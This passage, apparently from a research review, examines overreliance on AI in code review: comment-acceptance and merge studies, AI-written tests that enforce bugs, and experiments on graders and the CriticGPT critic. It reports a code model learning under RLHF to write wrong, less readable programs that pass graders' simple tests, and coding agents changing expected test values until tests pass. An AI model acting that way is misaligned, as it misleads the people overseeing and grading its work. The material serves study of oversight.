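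The label records what the author claims to have done, and authors may have clicked the quickest option. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be unreliable, so they also counted commits. They report 88 commits after the bot's comments and before any human comment, and another 69 after human comments, compared with roughly 1,040 bot comments marked as resolved. One commit can address several comments, but with so few commits it is hard to confirm that authors carried out every suggestion they marked as resolved.

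Even a suggestion that the author carried out may have been wrong. An author might accept a mistaken comment because it sounds authoritative, or because complying takes less time than arguing. The next table gives hypothetical results for two teams that each receive 100 AI comments, 70 right and 30 wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right comments carried out | 68 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Wrong comments carried out (overreliance) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
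| Comments marked as resolved | 74% | 74% |

Both teams have the same resolution rate, but Team B accepts most of the bot's mistakes and ignores a quarter of its good advice. To tell the teams apart, someone has to check which comments were right. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents, two people checked this by reading each pull request, inspecting the project and searching the web. They judged the truth of each comment's claim separately from the response of the pull request's author. Beko's records include no comparable judgments.

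Zhong and colleagues used a stricter measure of acceptance and found a much lower rate. They studied review comments that proposed replacement code, and counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changed the line in question, the new text was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived in the merged code. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones.

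The gap between 73.8% and 16.6% partly reflects differences in what was measured and in the setting. At Beko, authors had to answer every comment, while open-source authors can ignore a bot. The low rate suggests that developers do not accept AI suggestions wholesale, but we can't tell from it whether they rejected the right ones. Human reviewers also have an advantage unrelated to accuracy, since they can often withhold approval until the author makes the change they asked for.

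### Merge rates when only AI agents comment

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests written by AI agents according to who had commented on them. Projects merged 127 of the 281 pull requests (45.2%) that only review agents had commented on, and 804 of the 1,176 (68.4%) that only people had commented on. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the second.

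The paper concludes that review agents should add to human reviewers instead of replacing them. That may be good advice, but the comparison does not establish it. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a change they want, so a lack of human comments may mean that nobody was interested. In that case, pull requests with human comments would be merged more often even if the comments had no effect. The comparison also leaves out pull requests with a formal approval or request for changes.

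Chowdhury and colleagues blame part of the difference on low-quality comments. They measured the share of an agent's comments that contained keywords for serious problems such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. That share was 30% or less in 60.2% of the 98 unmerged pull requests with only AI comments. They did not measure it in the 127 that merged, which may have had just as many trivial comments, so the analysis cannot link poor comments to abandonment. A useful comment can also lack the keywords. GitHub's security scanner, a specialised tool, accounted for more of the 98 pull requests than any other agent.

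These merge rates are weak evidence about overreliance. They suggest that maintainers don't merge a change just because an AI agent has reviewed it, but a project that merges fewer changes may be rejecting faulty ones or ignoring good ones.

### Twice as many pull requests

A study by He and colleagues followed one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests through AI use. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, with logs of who used AI tools and when.

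Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That ratio includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied pull requests by about 1.46. Two methods that are more conservative give smaller effects, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The company provided AI tools without usage limits, so its gains are probably higher than most companies could expect.

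Review changed more than output did. The pool of reviewers grew by half while the total number of pull requests tripled.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

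The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may therefore have done as much visible reviewing as before but spread it over far more code. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-written changes and to 46% on other changes. Both studies count comments, so neither can rule out that reviewers read the code carefully without commenting.

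#### Flat merge and revert rates

The company's merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as "essentially flat", so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The merge rate is a poor test of quality when reviewing has changed. If reviewers become more lenient while the code gets worse, the share of changes that get merged can stay the same. Reverts are more informative because they come later, but a team usually reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and if undoing the change is easier than fixing it. The missing identity check that most of the observed engineers overlooked would probably never lead to a revert, since the program runs normally until someone exploits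 the flaw.

Even at a stable fault rate, the total number of faults also rises when developers submit more pull requests. Suppose 2% of pull requests contain a serious fault that reviewers miss. A developer who submits 21 a month adds such a fault about every two and a half months, and one who submits 44 adds one almost every month. At the company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier number, even though the share of pull requests that were reverted fell.

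He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the week or two after such a change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. But someone else may have made the repair, or the fault may have surfaced months later. The team had no data on which files each pull request touched, so it could not link a fix to the change that caused the problem. They state that merge and revert rates do not capture defects, incidents or the long-term work of maintaining the code.

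### Records that would measure overreliance

None of these records measures overreliance, because none identifies which changes or comments were wrong. The company's records come closest to showing a risk of it, since human comments became rarer while AI reviews became almost universal. The Beko labels and the adoption rates from Zhong and colleagues would become direct evidence if someone checked a sample of the comments for accuracy. Counts of unreviewed pull requests show where no check was recorded, and merge times are even less informative.

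To calculate an overreliance rate for reviewers, researchers need to count both the faulty changes that got through and those that reviewers caught.

Suppose reviewers catch faults in 20 AI-written pull requests, and 10 more turn out to be faulty after merging. The recorded miss rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. If another 10 merged pull requests contain faults that nobody has found yet, the true rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Estimates from records will therefore usually be too low and will rise over time. Researchers should give every change the same follow-up period, perhaps a year, before comparing them.

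Researchers also need to link each later fix to the pull request that introduced the fault. One method is to find the earlier change that introduced the lines the fix altered. This works for a wrong calculation but poorly for an omission, such as a missing security check, which has no line to trace. Incident reports and security audits could help with some of these cases. Researchers would then have to know what an AI reviewer had reported on each change before a person approved it, and compare the results with those for human-written changes of similar size and purpose in the same project.

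Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues for AI companies that could supply some of this information. In one, a company would examine past defects, record how much human and automated review each had received, and measure how long it took to find them. In the other, it would direct an AI system to sabotage research work and test whether the company's oversight would catch it. A company could similarly put harmless faults into ordinary pull requests. Because it would know which changes were wrong, it could count how many its usual reviewers approved.

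## AI-written tests that confirm the bugs in AI-written code

A survey by Rahman and colleagues found that many reviewers want a change to pass its tests before they start reading it. A coding agent often writes those tests itself, right after it writes the code. If it takes the expected results from the code, the tests will pass even when the code is wrong.

### Where the expected result comes from

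Test inputs are fairly easy to generate automatically. The test oracle, the part that states the expected result, is harder to generate because it depends on knowing what the program is supposed to do. Older tools avoided this problem. EvoSuite, a widely used generator of Java tests, runs the program and records whatever it returns as the expected result. Its tests can show that a later change has altered the program's behaviour, but they can't expose existing faults other than crashes.

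A language model could do better, because it can also use a written description. But if the code is in its prompt, it may work out the expected result from the code. Suppose a library charges nothing for the first three days a book is late and 50 cents for each day after that. This function is supposed to return the fee in cents.

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
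    return days_late * 50
```

A book that is five days late should cost 100 cents, for two chargeable days. The function returns 250, because the last line charges for all five. Here are two tests with the same input:

```python
def test_derived_from_code():
    assert late_fee(5) == 250

def test_derived_from_requirement():
    assert late_fee(5) == 100
```

The first test passes, and the second fails and exposes the bug. A reviewer could also easily accept the wrong value, since five days at 50 cents does come to 250.

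Researchers distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. An input triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one return different results for it. A test detects the fault only if its expected result is also right. Both tests above trigger the fault, but only the second detects it. A test with two late days would not trigger it, because both programs return a fee of 0. Yet that test and the code-derived test of five days together run every line of the function, so a coverage report would show 100%.

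A test derived from buggy code also makes the bug harder to fix, because the test starts to fail when someone corrects the function, and the developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. The 2023 survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* warned that generated tests could obstruct repairs in this way.

### What a passing test is worth

How far a pass should raise confidence in the code depends on how often faulty code would pass the same test. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

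P(correct given pass) = P(correct) × P(pass given correct) ÷ P(pass)

In this invented example, a model writes 100 functions, 60 of them correct, and correct functions pass their tests 95% of the time. The table compares two sets of tests, one that 20% of faulty functions pass and one that 90% pass.

| | Faulty code passes 20% of the time | Faulty code passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions that pass | 57 | 57 |
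| Faulty functions that pass | 8 | 36 |
| Chance that a passing function is correct | 57 of 65 (88%) | 57 of 93 (61%) |
| Chance that a failing function is correct | 3 of 35 (9%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Before testing, a function has a 60% chance of being correct. A pass raises that to 88% in the first case but only 61% in the second. A failure is also less informative in the second case, because nearly half of the functions that fail are correct and failed because the test was wrong.

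Adding more tests does little to fix this. Even if ten tests of the second kind made their mistakes independently, passing all ten would raise the chance to only about 72%, less than a single pass on a test of the first kind. Tests that one model derives from the same code are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A larger share of faulty code may also pass if a company trains a model to pass simple tests, since the model can learn to do so without meeting the requirement.

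### Do models follow the code or its purpose?

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether faulty code misleads a model's judgment of expected results. They gave four models Java code and a test from one of 24 open-source projects, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. The code was either the original or a version in which the researchers had put a small fault. The table shows how often the models accepted a correct expected result when their prompt contained the whole class (the unit of code that contains the tested method) and its documentation.

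| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |

All four models rejected the right answer more often when the code contradicted it. But three of them also rejected it in 40% to 56% of cases when the code was correct, which means much of their error did not come from copying bugs in the code.

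The experiment also largely left out the most worrying case, in which a test's wrong expected result matches what the faulty code returns. Its wrong expected results came from models' mistakes about correct code, so few would have matched. In the library example, this is like asking a model about a fee of 150 cents when the danger is that it accepts 250.

Models do pick up clues about the purpose of code. When the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var1", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points. A model can therefore infer from a name or comment what the code should do, even if the code does something else.

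That may explain why showing a model more of the faulty code sometimes helps. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 real bugs from Java projects on GitHub, each with a test that exposed it. They removed the expected result from each test and had GPT-4o mini or StarCoder, a model specialised in code, supply a new one. They counted an answer as accurate if the test then failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code.

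| In the prompt | Accurate | Compiled | Accurate, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test input only | 41% | 49% | 83% |
| Plus the buggy method | 40% | 59% | 68% |
| Plus the whole buggy class | 54% | 76% | 70% |

The last column, the first divided by the second, gives accuracy among tests that compiled. This was lower when the buggy code was in the prompt, which suggests that faulty code can mislead models. The overall figures seem to contradict this, but seeing the class appears to have helped mainly by letting more tests compile, because the model knew which methods existed. The groups are not quite comparable, since the tests that compile without any context may be the easiest ones.

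One of the bugs shows that code can include a statement of what it should do. A comment in the jsoup library described a copy of a list of permitted web-page elements as a "deep copy", but the copy still shared data with the original, so changing one affected the other. A model would write a test that exposes the bug if it followed the comment rather than the code. Every input in this experiment was already known to expose a bug, whereas in ordinary use a model would have to find such inputs itself.

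### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests written before and after the code in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve programming tasks from three public collections. They kept solutions that ran but gave wrong results, dropped any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

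To imitate a session with a coding assistant, the team placed the faulty solution in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and then asked for tests. In the comparison condition, the model received only the task description in a new conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The description-only tests did better for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points, and each difference was statistically significant.

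Adding the task description to a prompt that contained the code raised the tests' fault detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that was not significant for any model. The models seem to have relied on the code once they had it.

Test count and code coverage do not explain the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when the researchers included the code in the prompt and had it check its own answers, but these found fewer faults than the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone. Nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the code's lines. Tests based on the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, which suggests that their expected results were more accurate, though the researchers did not check this directly.

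*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Tests written from a description and correct code detected 47.4% of a set of constructed bugs, compared with 38.1% for tests written from a description and incorrect code.

At either detection rate in the 2026 experiment, a passing test is only weak evidence that the code is correct. If the undetected faults all pass, faulty code passes 75% of the time with tests written from the description and 86% with tests written after the code. Using the invented starting figures from before, a pass would raise the chance that the code is correct from 60% to about 66% in the first case and 62% in the second. The experiment used faults selected to be hard, so tests would catch more of an ordinary mixture.

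#### Triggered but not detected

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the gap between triggering faults and detecting them on a larger scale. They had five models write 233,300 programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. They discarded the easier faults, which at least a quarter of their tests triggered, and kept the hardest remaining one for each task and model, 6,066 in all. AI-written tests triggered roughly a third of these but detected only 1% to 2%.

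The detection rate is much lower than the 14% in the experiment on test order, partly because the faults were harder. Hamidi and colleagues also generated many of them from deliberately vague or incomplete task descriptions.

One study concludes that most faults in AI-written code are relatively easy to catch. But it rated each fault's difficulty by how many tests triggered it, and it used a correct program to recognise wrong results. A developer has no such program. The study also found that an AI-written test can trigger a fault and still have the wrong expected result, so even an easily triggered fault may go unnoticed.

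### How such tests last in real projects

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed AI-written tests through the later history of three large Python libraries, SciPy (for scientific computing), Qiskit (for quantum computing) and pandas (for data analysis). They took 145 merged pull requests and injected small faults into the code around each change, for example by reversing a comparison or altering a constant. They kept a fault only if the project's existing tests missed it and a model could write a test that exposed it.

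Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty change, revising it for up to six rounds until it passed and covered the changed lines. The team ran every test on both the faulty code and the original and grouped the results into four classes. The examples in the table refer to the library function.

| Class | Example | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
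| Fault-revealing | 5 days cost 100 | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 5 days cost 250 | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 2 days cost 0 | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 5 days cost 150 | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones, partly because test-writing tools commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This rule discards every fault-revealing test. Of the tests it would keep, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault.

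The rule also means that passing tests are no evidence that the code is correct. If a tool revises or discards tests until the remaining ones pass, correct and faulty code both pass every time. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the code is correct would stay at 60%.

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser (a part that searches for the best values), so an ordinary call with the default settings raised an error. The AI-written test required that error, which someone who knew the function would probably find strange. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error of some kind, so reviewers could reasonably start with those.

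#### Persistence and its limits

At the end of the period studied, after up to 49 later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. For nearly all the rest, developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually failed on 36% of these faults in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The persistence is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers re-inserted the same fault after every later change and left the test alone, so the two would continue to agree unless a change disturbed one of them. The result shows that ordinary development rarely corrects such a test by accident, but not how long a real fault would last, since users might report it and a developer might look for the cause.

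In a further simulation, which the team calls a deliberately adverse stress test, up to 24 faults built up in a project together with the tests that enforced them. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them.

All the faults were artificial, and the researchers admit that some were unrealistically obvious. They used a single small model, so a stronger one might notice more faults, although it would still have to produce tests that pass. Papadakis also co-wrote the 2024 study, the comparison of tests written before and after code, and the study by Hamidi and colleagues. The four studies share some methods, and two use the same five models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among four separate teams would be.

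### What weakens the effect

#### Withholding the code and writing tests first

Both measures prevent the model from copying the code, as long as the code is not in the conversation. The rise from 14% to 25% is the best evidence that this works. Even when the researchers made the task descriptions vaguer, tests written from them alone still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code together.

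But a model can misread the requirement, and it may misread it the same way when writing the code and the test. If it overlooks the free days in the library's rule both times, the test will miss the bug even when the function is hidden. This may be one reason the description-only tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

Hamidi and colleagues kept the test inputs that triggered a fault, removed the expected results, and had the model write new ones from the description without the code. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The gain appeared only in test suites selected by mutation testing, which favours tests that detect small deliberate changes to a program. Suites selected for line or branch coverage did not improve. The researchers attribute this to the inputs staying the same, but the inputs also stayed the same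 in the suites that improved.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) wrote a plain-language requirement for each of ten real bugs from one Java project and had five models write Java code that computes the expected results. They gave the models no code beyond the names and types needed to make a test compile. Depending on the model, the results matched the researchers' own reading of the requirement in an average of 66% to 89% of test cases. Four of the five models matched that reading 2 to 3 percentage points more often than they matched the actual program.

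This is encouraging for a pilot study, but the researchers derived each requirement from the bug's fix. Each one therefore described exactly the behaviour the programmers had got wrong, which real requirements often leave out. The researchers gave no model the code for comparison, so the study does not show how much withholding it helped. Performance also varied widely between bugs. All the models handled a time-zone bug perfectly, but none did well on one that involved choosing a number format by digit count.

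The names and types matter. In the experiment by Bodicoat and colleagues, only about half of the tests compiled when the model had only the test input. Giving the model each function's name, inputs and documentation, but not its body, might avoid both problems, although none of these studies directly compares this with showing the code.

Writing tests first also helps only if the tests aren't changed afterward. When a test fails, a coding agent that is allowed to edit both the code and the test can change the expected value from 100 to 250. The tools that Charoosaei and colleagues imitated similarly revise a test until it passes.

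#### Using a different model

The experiment on test order used the same model for code and tests, and its researchers left the use of a separate test-writing model to future work. A second model that sees the faulty code can copy the faulty behaviour into its tests, as the first did. If it sees only the description, it may avoid the first model's misreading, depending on how often the two make the same mistake. Using a different model that still sees the code is therefore probably less effective than withholding the code.

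#### Expected results written by people

A person who knows the requirement can supply the expected results and leave the rest of the test to the model. For the library function, they would only need to write down that five late days cost 1 euro. For existing tests, Charoosaei and colleagues similarly recommend checking the expected values against the specification or the description of the change. Checking them against the code's output would be useless, since the expected values in a fault-enforcing test always match it.

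Human-written tests miss bugs too. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that AI-written tests, generated with relevant context retrieved for the model, caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison probably favours the AI, because bugs recorded in a project's history had usually got past its existing tests. Still, it shows that AI-written tests can find real bugs and that people often leave the relevant case untested.

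#### Reporting failing tests

Tools could show developers the tests that fail instead of discarding them. In the three Python projects, this would have recovered the fault-revealing tests, but they made up only 11% to 14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code, and the rest were invalid. A developer would have had to look into seven to nine failures to find each real fault, and might soon stop looking.

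### Do passing AI-written tests make people trust the code?

The experiments in this section tested models and had no human participants. Charoosaei and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a developer merges the fault-enforcing tests. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people trust or accept faulty code more readily when AI-written tests pass, so the claim that such tests cause overreliance rests partly on inference.

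The inference is reasonable. At Stanford, one participant accepted insecure code after tests that checked only whether it worked. Reviewers could become overconfident in the same way here. Using the invented figures from earlier, a reviewer who assumes that faulty code rarely passes the tests would feel 88% sure of code that has only a 61% chance of being correct.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers are already wary. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, fewer respondents said they let tests decide whether they approve AI-written changes than human-written ones. These are self-reported habits, and respondents were not asked who had written the tests. A reviewer who discounts tests in general may still be reassured when a particular set of tests passes.

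An experiment could test whether AI-written tests increase overreliance by giving reviewers the same faulty change, either with no tests or with passing tests that a model derived from the code. If more reviewers accepted the change with the tests, the difference would measure the extra overreliance. The experiment would also need to include correct changes, because reviewers who learned to ignore all AI-written tests would lose the benefit of the useful ones.

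## Experiments on people grading model-written code

AI companies also pay people to judge model-written code, and they train the model on those judgements. A grader who approves a faulty program makes the same mistake as a reviewer who merges one, but the grader's mistake affects more than one project because it trains the model to write more programs of that kind.

### How grades feed training

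The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing a good one. People first grade many of the model's answers. Because having people grade every answer would cost too much, the company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the grade a person would give. Finally, the original model answers many more questions, and training makes answers with high predicted grades more likely.

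If graders simply approve or reject each program, the model's approval rate is

approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of its programs that are correct, t is the share of correct programs that graders approve, and f is the graders' false positive rate, the share of wrong programs they approve. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and graders approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. Training could raise it to 70% by making two thirds of the programs correct. It could also do so without fixing a single program, if the wrong ones became plausible enough for graders to approve half of them. The grades alone don't reveal which of these happened.

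Companies develop critic models mainly to lower f, by giving graders a list of possible faults in each program.

### Grading without critiques

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training raises the false positive rate. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter code model, small even for 2024, to imitate correct solutions to competition-style programming problems.

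The researchers had too few human grades of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated graders. In a pilot study, graders had mostly run each program on a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average. The rule therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the untrained model passed. Problems had 34 tests on average. The rule's correlation with graders was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between graders and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

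Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, on a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own inputs, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned more money for correct and confident verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
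|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate, on problems that both versions got wrong | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Graders approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose by 14.4 points. If correctness stays the same, an extra approval removes an error when the program is correct and adds one when it is wrong, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

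The graders took care with their work, spending slightly longer on the later programs and writing slightly more tests for them, with more varied inputs. Even before the training, though, they approved three in ten of the incorrect programs.

The sampling plan implies that the false positive rates come from about 100 problems, so the 95% interval for the 18.3-point increase is very roughly 5 to 32 points. Nine of the ten graders made more errors on the later programs, but a test across graders was only just significant (p = 0.049).

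#### How wrong programs got past the graders

Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a grader wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the grader's tests. One passed only 26.8% of the problem's official tests, but it passed all four of the grader's tests, and the grader marked it as certainly correct.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Graders who couldn't follow the logic had to depend on their own tests, and the model had learned to pass that kind of test.

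After training, the model also made fewer careless mistakes. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and graders easily spotted the error. The trained model's program made that check but was still wrong, and it passed all five of a grader's tests.

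#### Why the training had this effect

The library fee from the previous section (nothing for three days, then 50 cents for each further day) shows how this can happen. Suppose the two simplest tests use one and three late days. A program that always returns 0 passes both and earns the same reward as a correct one. If 5 of the model's first 100 attempts are correct and another 30 pass only the two simple tests, then 30 of the 35 rewarded programs are wrong, and training makes programs like them more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive anyone. Readable code also earned no extra reward, so the reward rule did not discourage the model from writing less readable code.

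Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only if its program passed every official test. Its programs were correct more often, the false positive rate rose much less, and graders' confidence became better calibrated. The training method was otherwise the same, so this comparison, on 160 of the 250 problems, suggests that the inaccurate reward caused most of the harm.

#### What limits the result

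The programming experiment trained the model on a crude imitation of human grades rather than on the grades themselves. A company that runs a thorough set of tests would not reward the same programs. The study's experiment on answering questions about long texts partly addresses this objection, because it used reward models learned from real human ratings. In that experiment, the false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

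It is harder to say what a stronger model would do. Such a model would solve more problems and so earn more of its reward with correct programs, but its remaining errors might be more convincing. Graders with more time or expertise could also change the result. The study gave students ten minutes per program and asked them only for a verdict, not an explanation of each fault.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to help people judge code. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages of the answer, and comments on possible faults in each passage. The participants were contractors from the pool that graded answers for training ChatGPT, and they had a median of five years' Python experience. When they wrote critiques themselves, they could run the code and took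 a median of about 50 minutes per answer.

#### Seeded and natural bugs

The team used two sets of known bugs. For the seeded bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to introduce subtle faults and described each one as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, a function that should return several empty lists became:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

`n_lists(3)` returns three empty lists, as it should, but all three are the same list in memory, so adding an item to one adds it to the others. Contractors had to check their bug against an earlier critic and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler.

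The natural bugs were real ChatGPT errors that an earlier grader had noticed and described. They were easier to find and less severe than the seeded ones. The sample also excludes natural errors that graders had approved, which matter most for overreliance.

Contractors compared several critiques of the same code, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. This could have made the critiques more persuasive without making them more accurate, the same problem as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Seeded bugs reduce that risk because the contractor knows about at least one real bug and can check whether the critique found it. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to check for, and critics trained without seeded bugs performed much worse.

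#### What the critiques achieved

Contractors evaluated the critic by comparing critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They could see a description of the known bug, and nobody rated their own critique. The table gives the results on natural bugs. Ties count as half, and the 95% intervals are approximate conversions of the paper's narrower ones.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | 95% interval |
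|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 58% to 67% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 56% to 65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57% to 69% |

OpenAI's public summary of the study also reports a 63% preference, but for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. On seeded bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both models caught far more of the bugs than contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter critiques, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

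Contractors in the assisted condition started from a critique written by CriticGPT, which they could edit, cut or extend. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, meaning that they less often missed a clear and severe problem, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Assisted contractors improved on the models by reporting fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though they still reported more than contractors working alone.

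The editing record fits this. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and often kept them unchanged, but rarely added any. In the GPT-4 review experiment, by contrast, reviewers added several issues of their own. The record doesn't show whether contractors stopped looking after checking the critic's comments or kept looking and found nothing more.

The critic's longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The team built a search procedure that generates many critiques and selects among them, with an adjustable preference for length. This let them choose any point along the trade-off, but they did not know which point would help graders most.

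#### A critique of the directory task

One example uses the directory task from the Stanford experiment, in which a function must open files only inside "/safedir". GPT-4 wrote the code, shortened here:

```python
def get_file_object(path):
    safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    file_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not file_path.startswith(safe_dir):
        raise FileAccessError("Access denied")
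    return open(file_path, "r")
```

CriticGPT warned that checking how the path begins is insecure, because an attacker could use symbolic links or a directory with a similar name. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` or another more robust check. Both risks are real, and a grader who had never heard of either could use the warning to reject the code. However, `os.path.commonpath` would fix only the problem with similar directory names.

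| Path requested | GPT-4's code | With `commonpath` on the same two paths |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Refused, correctly | Refused, correctly |
| /safedir_old/a.txt | Opens, wrongly | Refused, correctly |
| /safedir/b/a.txt, where b links elsewhere | Opens, wrongly | Opens, wrongly |

The last row fails either way because `os.path.abspath` does not resolve symbolic links. A grader needs only the warning, but a developer who copied the recommendation could believe it fixed both problems.

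In the same critique, CriticGPT also flagged the function for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages, and it described all the issues as needing fixes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the severity of these points. In its critique of a participant's answer to the Stanford encryption task, CriticGPT correctly identified the missing authentication tag, but at least one of its comments described a problem that did not exist.

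#### Second looks at "flawless" answers

The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a grader had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, another grader gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

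The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it does not show that the critiques made graders four times better at finding problems. If contractors took a second look at 1,000 "flawless" answers, they would lower the ratings of about 60. If the critic flagged 250 of those answers, contractors would also lower about 60 ratings (24% of 250), but would have to reread only a quarter of the answers. If it flagged 500, they would lower 120. The critic was clearly useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but it is less clear how much its comments improved the contractors' judgement of a given answer.

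Some of the lowered ratings could also be mistakes. The contractors had no independent correct verdict to compare with when they judged whether the criticism was right, so if one of them believed an invented problem, that judgment would count as a confirmation. Most of the answers were not code, so their correctness was often harder to check.

#### Whether graders reached better verdicts

In the main experiments, contractors wrote and compared critiques but did not decide whether to approve the code. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better grades and therefore to a better model. They did not test this by training a model on critique-assisted grades, because that would have been expensive. They note that the assumption could fail if a critic introduces a consistent bias of its own into the grades.

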